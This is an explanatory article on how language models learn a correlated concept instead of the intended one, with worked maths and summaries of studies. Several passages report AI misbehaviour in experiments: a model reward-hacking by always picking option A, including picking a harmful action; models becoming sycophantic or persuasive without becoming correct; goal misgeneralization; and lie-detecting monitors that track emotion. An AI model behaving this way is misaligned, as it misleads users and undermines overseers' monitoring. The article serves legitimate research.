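# Training language models to separate correlated but distinct concepts

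## Two concepts that usually occur together

In most collections of training examples, some properties go together. Correct answers tend to sound confident, and helpful replies often agree with the user. A model can fit such examples very well and still learn a different property from the one its developer intended. The mistake shows only when one property occurs without the other.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to tell computer code from prose. In the training data, all the code has Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. The classifier may learn to tell Spanish from English instead. It will then label every training passage correctly but mislabel a program with English comments and variable names as prose.

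Here, code versus prose is the *intended concept*, the one the developer wants the model to learn or act on. Language is the *correlated concept*, a different one that usually occurs with the intended concept in the training data. Many researchers would call it a spurious feature. Each concept has two values, so together they form a grid of four cells.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Agreeing cell: in the training data, with the label "code" | Conflict cell: missing from the training data |
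| English | Conflict cell: missing from the training data | Agreeing cell: in the training data, with the label "prose" |

The two concepts point to the same label in the *agreeing cells* and to different labels in the *conflict cells*, so a model's answers in the conflict cells show which concept it uses. The developer's collection has no passages from the conflict cells, a situation called *perfect confounding*. If it included a few English programs or Spanish essays, the confounding would be partial.

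Under partial confounding, a bad model can still score well. Suppose 1,000 training passages are correctly labeled, with 950 in the agreeing cells and 50 in the conflict cells. A model that uses only language gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which many developers would consider a success, but its accuracy on the conflict cells is 0%. It will also score 95% on a test set with the same mix. If it is later used on passages split evenly between agreeing and conflict cells, its accuracy will drop to 50%.

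Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, describe the trouble as a gap between two quantities. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) over all examples. The worst-group loss is the average loss in whichever cell has the highest one:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g P(g)\,L_g, \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g L_g$$

Here $g$ runs over the cells, $P(g)$ is the share of examples in cell $g$, and $L_g$ is the average loss in that cell. If the loss counts errors, the language-only model has an average loss of 5% and a worst-group loss of 100%.

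Ordinary datasets contain partial confounding that nobody planned. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that reviews about certain subjects, such as food in restaurant reviews or music in film reviews, were mostly positive. The researchers then increased the imbalance by keeping only the majority label for each subject, and trained the small language model DistilBERT on the result. Its average accuracy on texts that mention the subject fell from 79.4% to 74.3%. The shortcut need not depend on particular words, because the model represents different words for the same concept in similar ways. A model that has linked "burger" and "salsa" with praise may extend the link to "steak", even if it never saw that word in training.

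### Why perfect confounding leaves the choice open

With 50 conflict passages in the training set, a model that relies on language pays for 50 errors, and the penalty pushes it some way towards code. Under perfect confounding that pressure is gone. Write $c(x)$ for the label that the intended concept gives a passage $x$, $s(x)$ for the label that the correlated concept gives it, and $y$ for the label in the data. On all $n$ training passages $c(x_i) = s(x_i) = y_i$, so for any loss $\ell$

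$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(c(x_i), y_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(s(x_i), y_i).$$

Each further passage from the agreeing cells adds the same amount to both sides. A million more Spanish programs would change nothing.

A rule can also combine the two concepts. Passages that are only Spanish and passages that are only code can each take either label, so four rules fit the data equally well: go by code, go by language, answer "code" only when a passage is both Spanish and code, or answer "code" when it is at least one of them. With richer inputs, the number of possible rules is unlimited. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training algorithm finds.

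So the choice has to come from outside information, such as an instruction that names the concept, or otherwise from the model's prior leanings, meaning whatever its design, training algorithm and earlier training incline it towards. Jiang and colleagues describe one such leaning, simplicity bias, in which neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits and sometimes completely neglect a more informative one. For some classifiers, a single number per feature, called the feature strength, predicts which of two perfectly confounded features they will rely on.

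Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, observed such leanings in agents trained to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. The rewarded object always had the same colour and shape, so agents could earn the reward by following either one. In new mazes with two objects, the agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour. When the training had two stages with different objects, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

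A language model can face the same ambiguity. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They rewarded models for choosing the correct option, so solving the problem and picking A earned the same reward. Then they tested the models with the options shuffled. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what always picking A would give. A control trained on shuffled options got about 67%. After the same training with the answer always at A, larger Qwen2.5 models had high accuracy and little preference for A. The questions and the reward were identical, so the difference must come from how the models differed before this training.

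### Basic training terms

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a set of good replies to users. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes between input and output. A successful probe shows that the activations carry certain information, but the model may not use it.

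Much fine-tuning relies on comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, with the better one labelled. A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a fixed reference model as the baseline. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO can reduce its loss through any feature that helps to predict the winner, whether or not that feature made the response better.

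### Three different failures

A model that acts on the correlated concept may have gone wrong in any of three ways, and a fix for one may not help with another.

A model may not represent the distinction at all, meaning that nothing in its activations separates the two concepts. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a possible example. Models had to answer questions about people they knew of and refuse questions about unknown people, and the experiment varied how strongly the style of the question correlated with the right behaviour. As this correlation grew stronger, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer about unknown ones. Most methods for detecting their false answers also got worse, including perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model), which had been almost perfect without the correlation. These results would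 fit a model that no longer distinguishes knowing from not knowing, but detectors use only some of the available signals, so the model could still represent the difference in a way they don't measure.

Other models represent the distinction but do not use it. Mishra and colleagues found that their models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose option A anyway. A second language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of test items, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19% and 0%. The two measures differ so much that the true rate is hard to determine, but both rose sharply. A further 200 training steps on shuffled options brought the judge's figure for this model below 1%, which suggests that the model had the ability all along. Qwen2.5-1.5B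 recovered less well and stayed at about 25%.

Finally, the labels themselves may follow the wrong concept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but were not correct more often, because the judges had rewarded answers that looked good. Labels like these would reverse the scores in the example of 1,000 passages. If the 50 conflict passages carry the label that language suggests, the language-only model scores 100% and a model that has learned the intended concept scores 95%. Training on more conflict passages labeled by the same judges would push the model further from the intended concept.

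### Accidental and meaningful correlations

A hotel's street number has nothing to do with its quality. If the better hotels in a training set had even numbers, a model could learn the pattern, but a model that ignored street numbers would lose nothing of value. Real preference data contain similar accidental patterns in wording. In the mathematics part of one preference dataset, *UNMASK* (2026) found that the odds of being the preferred response were about 23 times as high for responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step". The phrase may well accompany careful solutions, but adding it to a wrong solution does not make the solution better.

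Developers sometimes want a model to take the correlated concept into account. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast punctuation in a review, which is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable, with negation words such as "not". A model that takes every "not" as a sign of a bad review will misread "not bad at all". Even an ideal reader needs negation words, but their effect depends on the context. Joshi and colleagues call such a feature necessary but not sufficient for the prediction.

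People who want to be kind soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, expected warm language and accommodating behaviour to occur together in the human text that models learn from. They rewrote model replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them. The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except for a drop in the smallest model.

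Fine-tuning itself does not seem to be the cause, because three of the models were also fine-tuned in the same way on cold, concise replies and did about as well as the originals or better. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, but the direction of the result is hard to explain without warmth. A developer who wants a warm model cannot simply train it to be indifferent to agreement, because a warm and honest assistant should agree with users who are right. The training needs to remove only agreement with false claims.

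### "Spurious correlation" and "shortcut learning"

The older of the two terms, "spurious correlation", comes from statistics. Karl Pearson used it in 1897 for the correlation that appears when someone divides two unrelated measurements by the same third one. It later covered any correlation between two variables where neither causes the other, whether it arises by chance or from a common cause. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which both depend on the moon. That correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense but could still help someone predict tides.

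Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on the causal definition. In 126 papers, the concern was correlations that fail to carry over to new data, and in 104 it was correlations irrelevant to the task. Another 80 were concerned with harm and 53 with departures from how a human would decide (a paper could count more than once). Formal definitions also differ. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a proposal under which any single word that shifts the probability of a label is spuriously correlated with it. In "the pizza was amazing", that would include "amazing" as well as "pizza". An alternative is to ask whether changing the word would change the correct label. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends mostly on what the developer expects of a model, and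 seldom on the data alone.

An early example of the problem is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) recounts a story, which it presents as legend, about a military tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather in the photographs. Bell and Wang describe a better-documented case, a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in which the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues helped establish a newer name for the problem, "shortcut learning", in 2020. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so the term emphasizes what the model does with the data.

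### Goals as well as classifications

While a classifier that has learned the wrong concept gives wrong labels, an agent that has done so can competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*. In the standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers set a goal that is a poor stand-in for what they want. Misspecification corresponds to labels that follow the wrong concept. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct on every training example and still fit more than one goal.

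Success in training is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels in the agreeing cells "non-distinguishing" and those in the conflict cells "distinguishing". In its two games where a mouse looks for cheese, every training method earned high returns on the non-distinguishing levels. A third game has keys and chests. Its distinguishing levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys probably values keys for themselves.

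The option-A experiment suggests that a learned rule can carry over to unrelated tasks. On 50 questions from unrelated school and college subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80% of items after the confounded training, against 24 to 32% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model, which had trained only on mathematics problems with correct answers, a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It picked the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when that option was A, and never when it was B. This test used a single prompt and is no evidence about the model's values in general.

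## Which of two correlated concepts a model learns

When two concepts are perfectly confounded, a developer would like to know in advance which one a model tends to learn. A 2026 project measured these tendencies for 37 text features and expressed them as feature strengths. A human researcher designed the experiments, and AI agents carried out most of them, partly through an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

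### How the study measured feature strength

Each feature in the study has two values, such as Spanish and English. A program can insert some features, such as a random string, all capitals or leetspeak (digits in place of certain letters). Others concern style, such as hedging or emotional tone. A few concern content that matters for AI safety, such as whether a passage contains false claims, gives harmful advice or goes along with a user's mistake.

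The 37 features make 666 pairs, and for 663 of them the researchers could build all four cells of the grid. They trained a classifier on the two agreeing cells of each pair and tested it on the two conflict cells. Then they reversed the correlation, so that the classifier learned to separate, for example, English code from Spanish prose, and repeated the training and testing. That made 1,326 contests, most of them on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model.

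Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked both features in each one. The two classes used the same pool of topics. The prompt contained a passage and a question about whether it belonged to category X or Y, with no hint of what the letters meant.

Take language (feature $A$) against code (feature $B$). In a conflict cell, let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the label that language suggests. The study converts $p$ to log-odds and averages over the two conflict cells:

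$$D_{AB} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right]$$

$D_{AB}$ is positive when the classifier follows language and negative when it follows code. If it follows language at 95% on Spanish prose and at 99% on English code, the two terms are about 2.9 and 4.6, and the margin is about 3.8. These values are in nats because the logarithm is natural.

The rating model then gives every feature a strength $s$, such that

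$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Chess ratings work similarly, in that each player has one number and the expected result depends only on the difference between the two players' numbers. Adding 10 to every strength would therefore not change any prediction. To test the model, the researchers left out one pair, fitted the strengths to all the other pairs and predicted the missing margin.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe on averaged activations |
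|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in held-out margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner of the held-out pair predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| *A* beats *C*, when *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C* | 98.4% | 99.7% |

If the winners were random, the last two rows would show 50%. Simpler explanations did much worse at predicting the winner. Differences in length predicted it 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. The ranking was similar in four other models, which came from three model families and had up to 32 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

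The test is a little easier than it sounds, because each feature in the omitted pair still appears in dozens of other contests. A developer with a new concept would have to run some contests before the rating model could predict anything about it. The rating model also covers only two features at a time, and the ranking partly broke down when six features competed at once.

The researchers did no detailed code review and only spot-checked the generated passages, which were their biggest worry. They were about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. Bad passages would probably most affect the results for concepts such as lying, where a language model has to judge whether each claim is true. They would hardly affect the results for writing in all capitals, because a program applied the capitals.

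### Why a probe follows the feature that moves activations more

The study's main probe uses activations averaged over all of a passage's tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes). A short derivation explains why strengths should subtract for this probe.

Let $a$ be the difference between the average activations for the two values of feature $A$, with $B$ balanced so that its effect cancels. Let $b$ be the same difference for feature $B$. Suppose that the two features simply add to a baseline $m$. A passage then has activation

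$$h = m + \tfrac{1}{2}u\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}v\,b,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which value of each feature the passage has.

In the agreeing cells $u = v$, so the two training classes have means $m + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$ and $m - \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$. A probe with a heavy penalty on large weights points roughly along the difference between these means, which is $a + b$. It scores a passage by $(a+b)\cdot(h-m)$ and picks the first class when the score is positive. In the conflict cell with $u = +1$ and $v = -1$, the average score is

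$$(a+b)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a|^2 - |b|^2\right).$$

The terms that mix $a$ and $b$ cancel at any angle between them. If $|a|$ is larger than $|b|$, the score is positive and the probe's prediction matches $A$. In the other conflict cell, the score and the label for $A$ both change sign, so the prediction still matches $A$.

With $|a| = 3$ and $|b| = 1$, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(9-1) = 4$. If the two directions are perpendicular, the score in the agreeing cells is $\tfrac{1}{2}(9+1) = 5$. The probe is almost as confident on the conflict passages as on its training data, so its confidence is a poor way to detect that the two concepts' labels differ. The strengths are $\tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2 = 4.5$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}|b|^2 = 0.5$, and their difference is again 4. Because strength grows with the square of the activation difference, a feature that moves activations three times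 as far is nine times as strong.

The measurements fit this account well, even for unusual cases such as the random string and all capitals. Real activations are not perfectly additive, and the relation between activation difference and strength is slightly curved. The derivation still explains why leetspeak and language rank at the top, since they affect nearly every token and so shift the average a long way.

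It also suggests that a developer can do little to change a probe's choice by making the intended concept more obvious. The researchers rewrote passages to intensify the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie. This moved the probe's margin by only 0.22 nats on average, when margins were often 5 to 20 nats, and it changed the winner in one contest out of 663.

### Where fine-tuning differs

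A probe uses the model's existing activations, but fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them, so a cue that barely affects the average activation can become decisive. Cue strengths under fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with those for the probe, and the inserted marks accounted for much of the disagreement. A single planted string was far stronger under fine-tuning than its effect on the average activation would suggest.

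The researchers could not establish why. They suspect the cause is attention, which lets a model's processing of one token draw on others. Attention can pick out a cue at a single position and carry it to the point where the model answers. Consistent with this, the rank correlation between activation differences and fine-tuning strength rose from 0.63 to 0.85 when they measured the differences at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

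Fine-tuning also responded more to intensity. Exaggerating the less favored feature moved the margin by about 3.7 nats on average, which was enough to make the model switch to it in 58% of near-ties but not when the margin was large. Labeled examples where the concepts conflict, or a prompt that names the intended concept, can also change which concept the model follows. So even if a probe follows the wrong concept, a fine-tuned classifier may not.

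The features that won under fine-tuning also won under other kinds of training. In an earlier round with 21 features, the researchers trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. On pairs with a clear gap in strength, the behaviour always followed the feature that the label classifier had learned. On the clear pairs they tried with both methods, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning produced the same winners.

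### Why the low rank of safety concepts matters

Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI ranked among the weakest features. This is a problem for anyone training a classifier to monitor a model. If the lies in the training set are also more emotional than the true statements, the classifier will probably learn to detect emotion instead of lying.

In the study's example of this contest, a test passage written in a flat tone said that underground clockwork engines cause the tides and that the Mediterranean rises six kilometres every Tuesday. Every sentence was false, but the classifier still favoured the class for unemotional text by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. Subtle or badly written falsehoods are unlikely to explain this result.

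The low rank might reflect the model's small size, since judging truth takes knowledge that a 1.7-billion-parameter model may lack. The researchers repeated these contests on Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large. All the safety concepts became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained a lot and became competitive, but the others gained less and mostly stayed near the bottom. Probes improved less than fine-tuned classifiers.

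Evidence from full-scale training also suggests that making a model larger only partly prevents it from learning accidental patterns in its training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The models learned from these examples to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, for instance, and to drop their usual friendly opening when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model showed such patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them.

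### Reversals and near-ties

If strength alone determined which concept a model learns, the direction of the correlation would not matter. The derivation predicts that it doesn't matter for the probe. Training on the reversed pairing makes the probe point along $a - b$, but its score in the new conflict cells is again $\tfrac{1}{2}(|a|^2 - |b|^2)$.

Fine-tuning sometimes breaks this rule. The model learned mood when the training data paired confidence with happiness and hedging with sadness, but it learned confidence when those pairings were swapped. Swapping the pairings also changed which feature the model learned when the two features were sycophancy and hedging, or sycophancy and the use of parentheses. Such reversals were more common when the two features had similar directions in the model's activations, but some similar pairs showed no reversal, and no rule was found that predicts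 them.

When two features were almost equally strong, the model used neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave the same letter to nearly every passage. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. A developer therefore learns little from a single run on such a pair.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers had studied the same competition in image classifiers and small networks for years. One of their explanations, simplicity bias, needs a definition of "simple". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and four if the two classes alternate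 in five bands.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data in which one simple feature and many complex features each predicted the label perfectly. A single cut along the simple feature separated the two classes, while along each complex feature the classes alternated across five bands. The networks used only the simple feature. In an image version, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle. Shuffling the digits among the test pictures reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. On the synthetic data, the networks still relied on the simple feature when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex features could reach 100%.

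Simplicity bias says which feature wins, and gradient starvation describes how it shuts out the loser. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example with margin $z$ (positive when the network is right) has loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The push that it gives to the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}.$$

At the start, the margin $z$ is 0 and the push is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the margin to 4, the push is about 0.018, or one twenty-eighth as much. Examples that the easy feature already handles therefore contribute very little to further learning, including learning of the harder feature. Under perfect confounding, this is true of every example.

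*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined feature $i$ as starving feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to $j$. Their "strength" differs from the ratings above because it measures how much small changes to the weights along a feature move the network's output. They proved that starvation occurs for two coupled features of unequal strength in a linear approximation of a network.

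Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This stops the network from growing ever more confident through one feature, so the others still receive a useful gradient. In a toy task where an ordinary network had ignored one of two dimensions, a network with this penalty used both. This would only partly solve the problem for perfectly confounded concepts, because a model that uses both has still not learned which one its developer meant.

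### Predictivity and availability

A pretrained language model has already learned to compute many complicated properties of text, so what is simple for an untrained network may not predict what the pretrained model will use. Other work examines how accessible a feature is to the particular model. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Before training, a probe could read colour from the networks most accurately, then shape, then texture. They trained networks on data where two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. Afterwards, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture. In some layers, the less readable of the two properties was harder to read than before training.

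In a second experiment, the network preferred the easy feature even when it was less reliable than the hard one. The hard feature, which required the network to combine several inputs, matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature matched it 80% of the time.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) names the two factors predictivity and availability. *Predictivity* is the share of training examples in which the feature points to the correct label. *Availability* is how easily the model can extract the feature from its input. When two features are perfectly confounded, both have a predictivity of 100%, so they can differ only in availability. The feature-strength ratings can therefore be read as measurements of availability for one training method.

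To vary availability, Hermann and colleagues made one feature larger in the input or hid it behind more layers of nonlinear processing. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which gives each feature only the weight that it deserves. A feature with 85% predictivity drew too much reliance away from one with 90% when its scale was 64 times as large, and deeper networks showed a stronger bias. For an approximation of a two-layer network with ReLU units (a common nonlinear component), they derived that feature 1 has more influence than feature 2 when

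$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the scale of a feature and $\mu_i$ rises with its predictivity. A feature with $\mu = 1$ is right about 84% of the time, and one with $\mu = 2$ about 98%. If the first has three times the scale, it has more influence, because 9 is greater than 4.

The condition compares squared magnitudes, as the derivation for the probe does. This appears to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks lack this bias, since a probe is linear. The results probably differ because their features were noisy and sometimes indicated different labels. A linear model could learn from those examples how reliable each feature was, and give a small but reliable one a large weight. Perfectly confounded data contain no such examples, so the penalty on large weights favours the feature with the larger activation difference, which needs less weight for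 the same effect.

In photographs, the background is often the more available feature. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to distinguish land birds from water birds, mostly shown against matching scenery. The networks relied on the scenery more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds shown against mismatched scenery.

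Availability has no single mathematical definition, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes. The paper gives a formula for predictivity but uses a proxy for availability suited to its own artificial task. Predictivity and availability may not be independent. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the correct label.

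For language models, researchers usually estimate how easy a feature is to extract by measuring how easily a probe can learn it. According to *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), experiments by Lovering and colleagues suggest that the amount of fine-tuning data a model needs before it relies on the intended feature is related to how easy that feature is to extract compared with the spurious one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found similarly that when models learned from rewards, features that were easier to extract after pretraining were more likely to influence the final model. Its tasks ranged from ones where the spurious feature was about five times as easy to extract as the intended one to ones where the reverse was true.

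### Making the correlated concept harder to extract

If availability affects which concept a model learns, hiding the correlated concept should help the model learn the intended one. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models, which sometimes fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. The intended concept is the fact, such as where a person was born. The correlated concept is the language of the sentence, which is a clue to the birthplace because Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often.

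Researchers trained small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts in two invented languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. All the models could recall a fact in the language where they had learned it, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

In one comparison, Blum and colleagues varied how well a text's language predicted which cities and years it mentioned. They added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset. In one copy, this evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and in the other it widened the gaps. Recall across languages was consistently worse with the wider gaps. Evening out the frequencies helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.

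Another comparison varied how easy the language was to recognize. With whole words as tokens, almost every token identified the language. With single lower-case characters, a model had to combine many tokens to tell the languages apart. Among models trained with the same share of facts in both languages, the lower-case models always transferred best. Switching to characters changes other things too, so Blum and colleagues included a third version that used characters but put one language in capitals. This made the languages easy to recognize again, and transfer got worse. Since the two character versions differed only in capitalization, the comparison is good evidence that extractability itself affected the result.

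The models' activations suggest how this happens. Early in training, the models that later transferred poorly went through a phase in which their activations were more similar for sentences in the same language than for sentences stating the same fact. Blum and colleagues measured this by dividing the similarity between versions of a fact in different languages by the similarity between versions in the same language. This ratio had a correlation of 0.97 with recall across languages. Some information about language remained in the activations even after the models had learned the facts and no longer needed it as a clue.

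These models recalled single facts, and names and cities were spelled the same in both languages, so real multilingual training is harder. Blum and colleagues also tested four recent open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answers tended to be more consistent with their English answers in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments, because languages that share many tokens with English may also resemble it in other ways or have more training text.

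## Adding and editing data to break the correlation

The most direct way to fix a correlation in training data is to add examples that break it. A developer whose code samples are all in Spanish can collect some English programs and Spanish essays and label them by the intended concept. Developers can also give more weight to the conflict examples they already have, or create new ones by editing existing examples.

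### How many conflict examples it takes

The feature-strength study took perfectly confounded data and added passages from both conflict cells, labelled by the weaker feature, as a developer would label them if that feature were the intended concept. For both probes and fine-tuned classifiers, the result depended on the number of these counterexamples rather than their share of the training data. A developer who doubles the agreeing examples would therefore not need to double the counterexamples. Gradient starvation may explain this, because agreeing examples that the classifier already handles barely affect its training.

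Sometimes a developer can fill only one of the two conflict cells, for instance with Spanish essays but no English programs. Labelling the essays "prose" rules out classifying by language alone. The model could still learn to answer "code" only when a passage is both Spanish and code, which would make it label every English program "prose". How it classifies English programs therefore still depends on its prior biases.

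To see how often a third cell is enough, the researchers trained on three cells for all 663 pairs and tested on the fourth. The third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and recovered the fourth cell in 69% of cases. It failed systematically once the gap in feature strength passed about 12.7 nats, mostly when the intended concept was a safety behaviour such as lying. It also barely helped when the correlated feature changed the whole text, as leetspeak does. A developer whose lie detector responds to emotion should therefore probably collect emotional true statements as well as calm lies.

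### Giving rare examples more weight

Take the earlier set of 1,000 passages with 50 from the conflict cells, and suppose that both labels and both languages are equally common. A standard formula gives each passage the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)},$$

where $y$ is its label and $c$ its language. Each conflict cell holds 2.5% of the passages, so a conflict passage gets a weight of $0.25/0.025 = 10$. A passage from an agreeing cell gets $0.25/0.475$, or about 0.53. The 50 conflict passages now count for as much in total as the other 950, and a model that uses only language has a weighted accuracy of 50%.

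The drawback of reweighting is that the results depend heavily on a few passages. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the weighted set is equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted passages. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, make the more general point that reweighting can require more data as the correlation gets stronger. Under perfect confounding, $P(y,c)$ is zero in the conflict cells, so there are no passages in them to reweight.

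A better-known method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss on whichever cell the model handles worst, instead of the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on three datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Waterbirds has photographs of land and water birds, mostly against matching scenery. CelebA has celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, and blond men are rare. MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and negation words usually accompany the label "contradiction". The table gives test accuracy in the worst cell.

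| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone did almost nothing on two of the datasets. A large network can memorize its whole training set, including the 56 water birds on land among the 4,795 Waterbirds photographs. The training loss is then close to zero in every cell, so minimizing the worst-group loss barely changes the network, even if it fails on new photographs of water birds on land. Stopping training before the network had memorized everything solved much of this problem, and on the two image datasets so did a strong penalty on large weights. Early stopping did not help without group DRO. Ordinary training that stopped early reached only 6.7% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds cell.

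Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that two simpler methods, reweighting the cells and discarding examples until the cells were equal in size, matched the best methods of the time. Discarding seems to suit large networks better than reweighting does. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), making a network larger reduced its worst-group error after discarding but increased it after reweighting. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models can be more robust after fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset than on a large imbalanced one.

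These results are hard to reconcile with the feature-strength study, because discarding agreeing examples raises the fraction of conflict examples without changing their number. Memorization may explain the discrepancy. If a network can memorize a few odd photographs, training on them does little to change the rule it uses for the rest, and the study's text features may have been easier to learn as general rules.

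A more recent method, last-layer retraining, retrains only the final layer of an ordinarily trained network on held-out data. It assumes that the network has learned both concepts but that its final layer relies too much on the wrong one. The method sometimes helped even when the held-out data seemed as imbalanced as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation for this based on the geometry of the network's features and found no support for it. The gains came mainly from better balance between the cells, and retraining the last layer brought no improvement when the balance was the same as in the original training.

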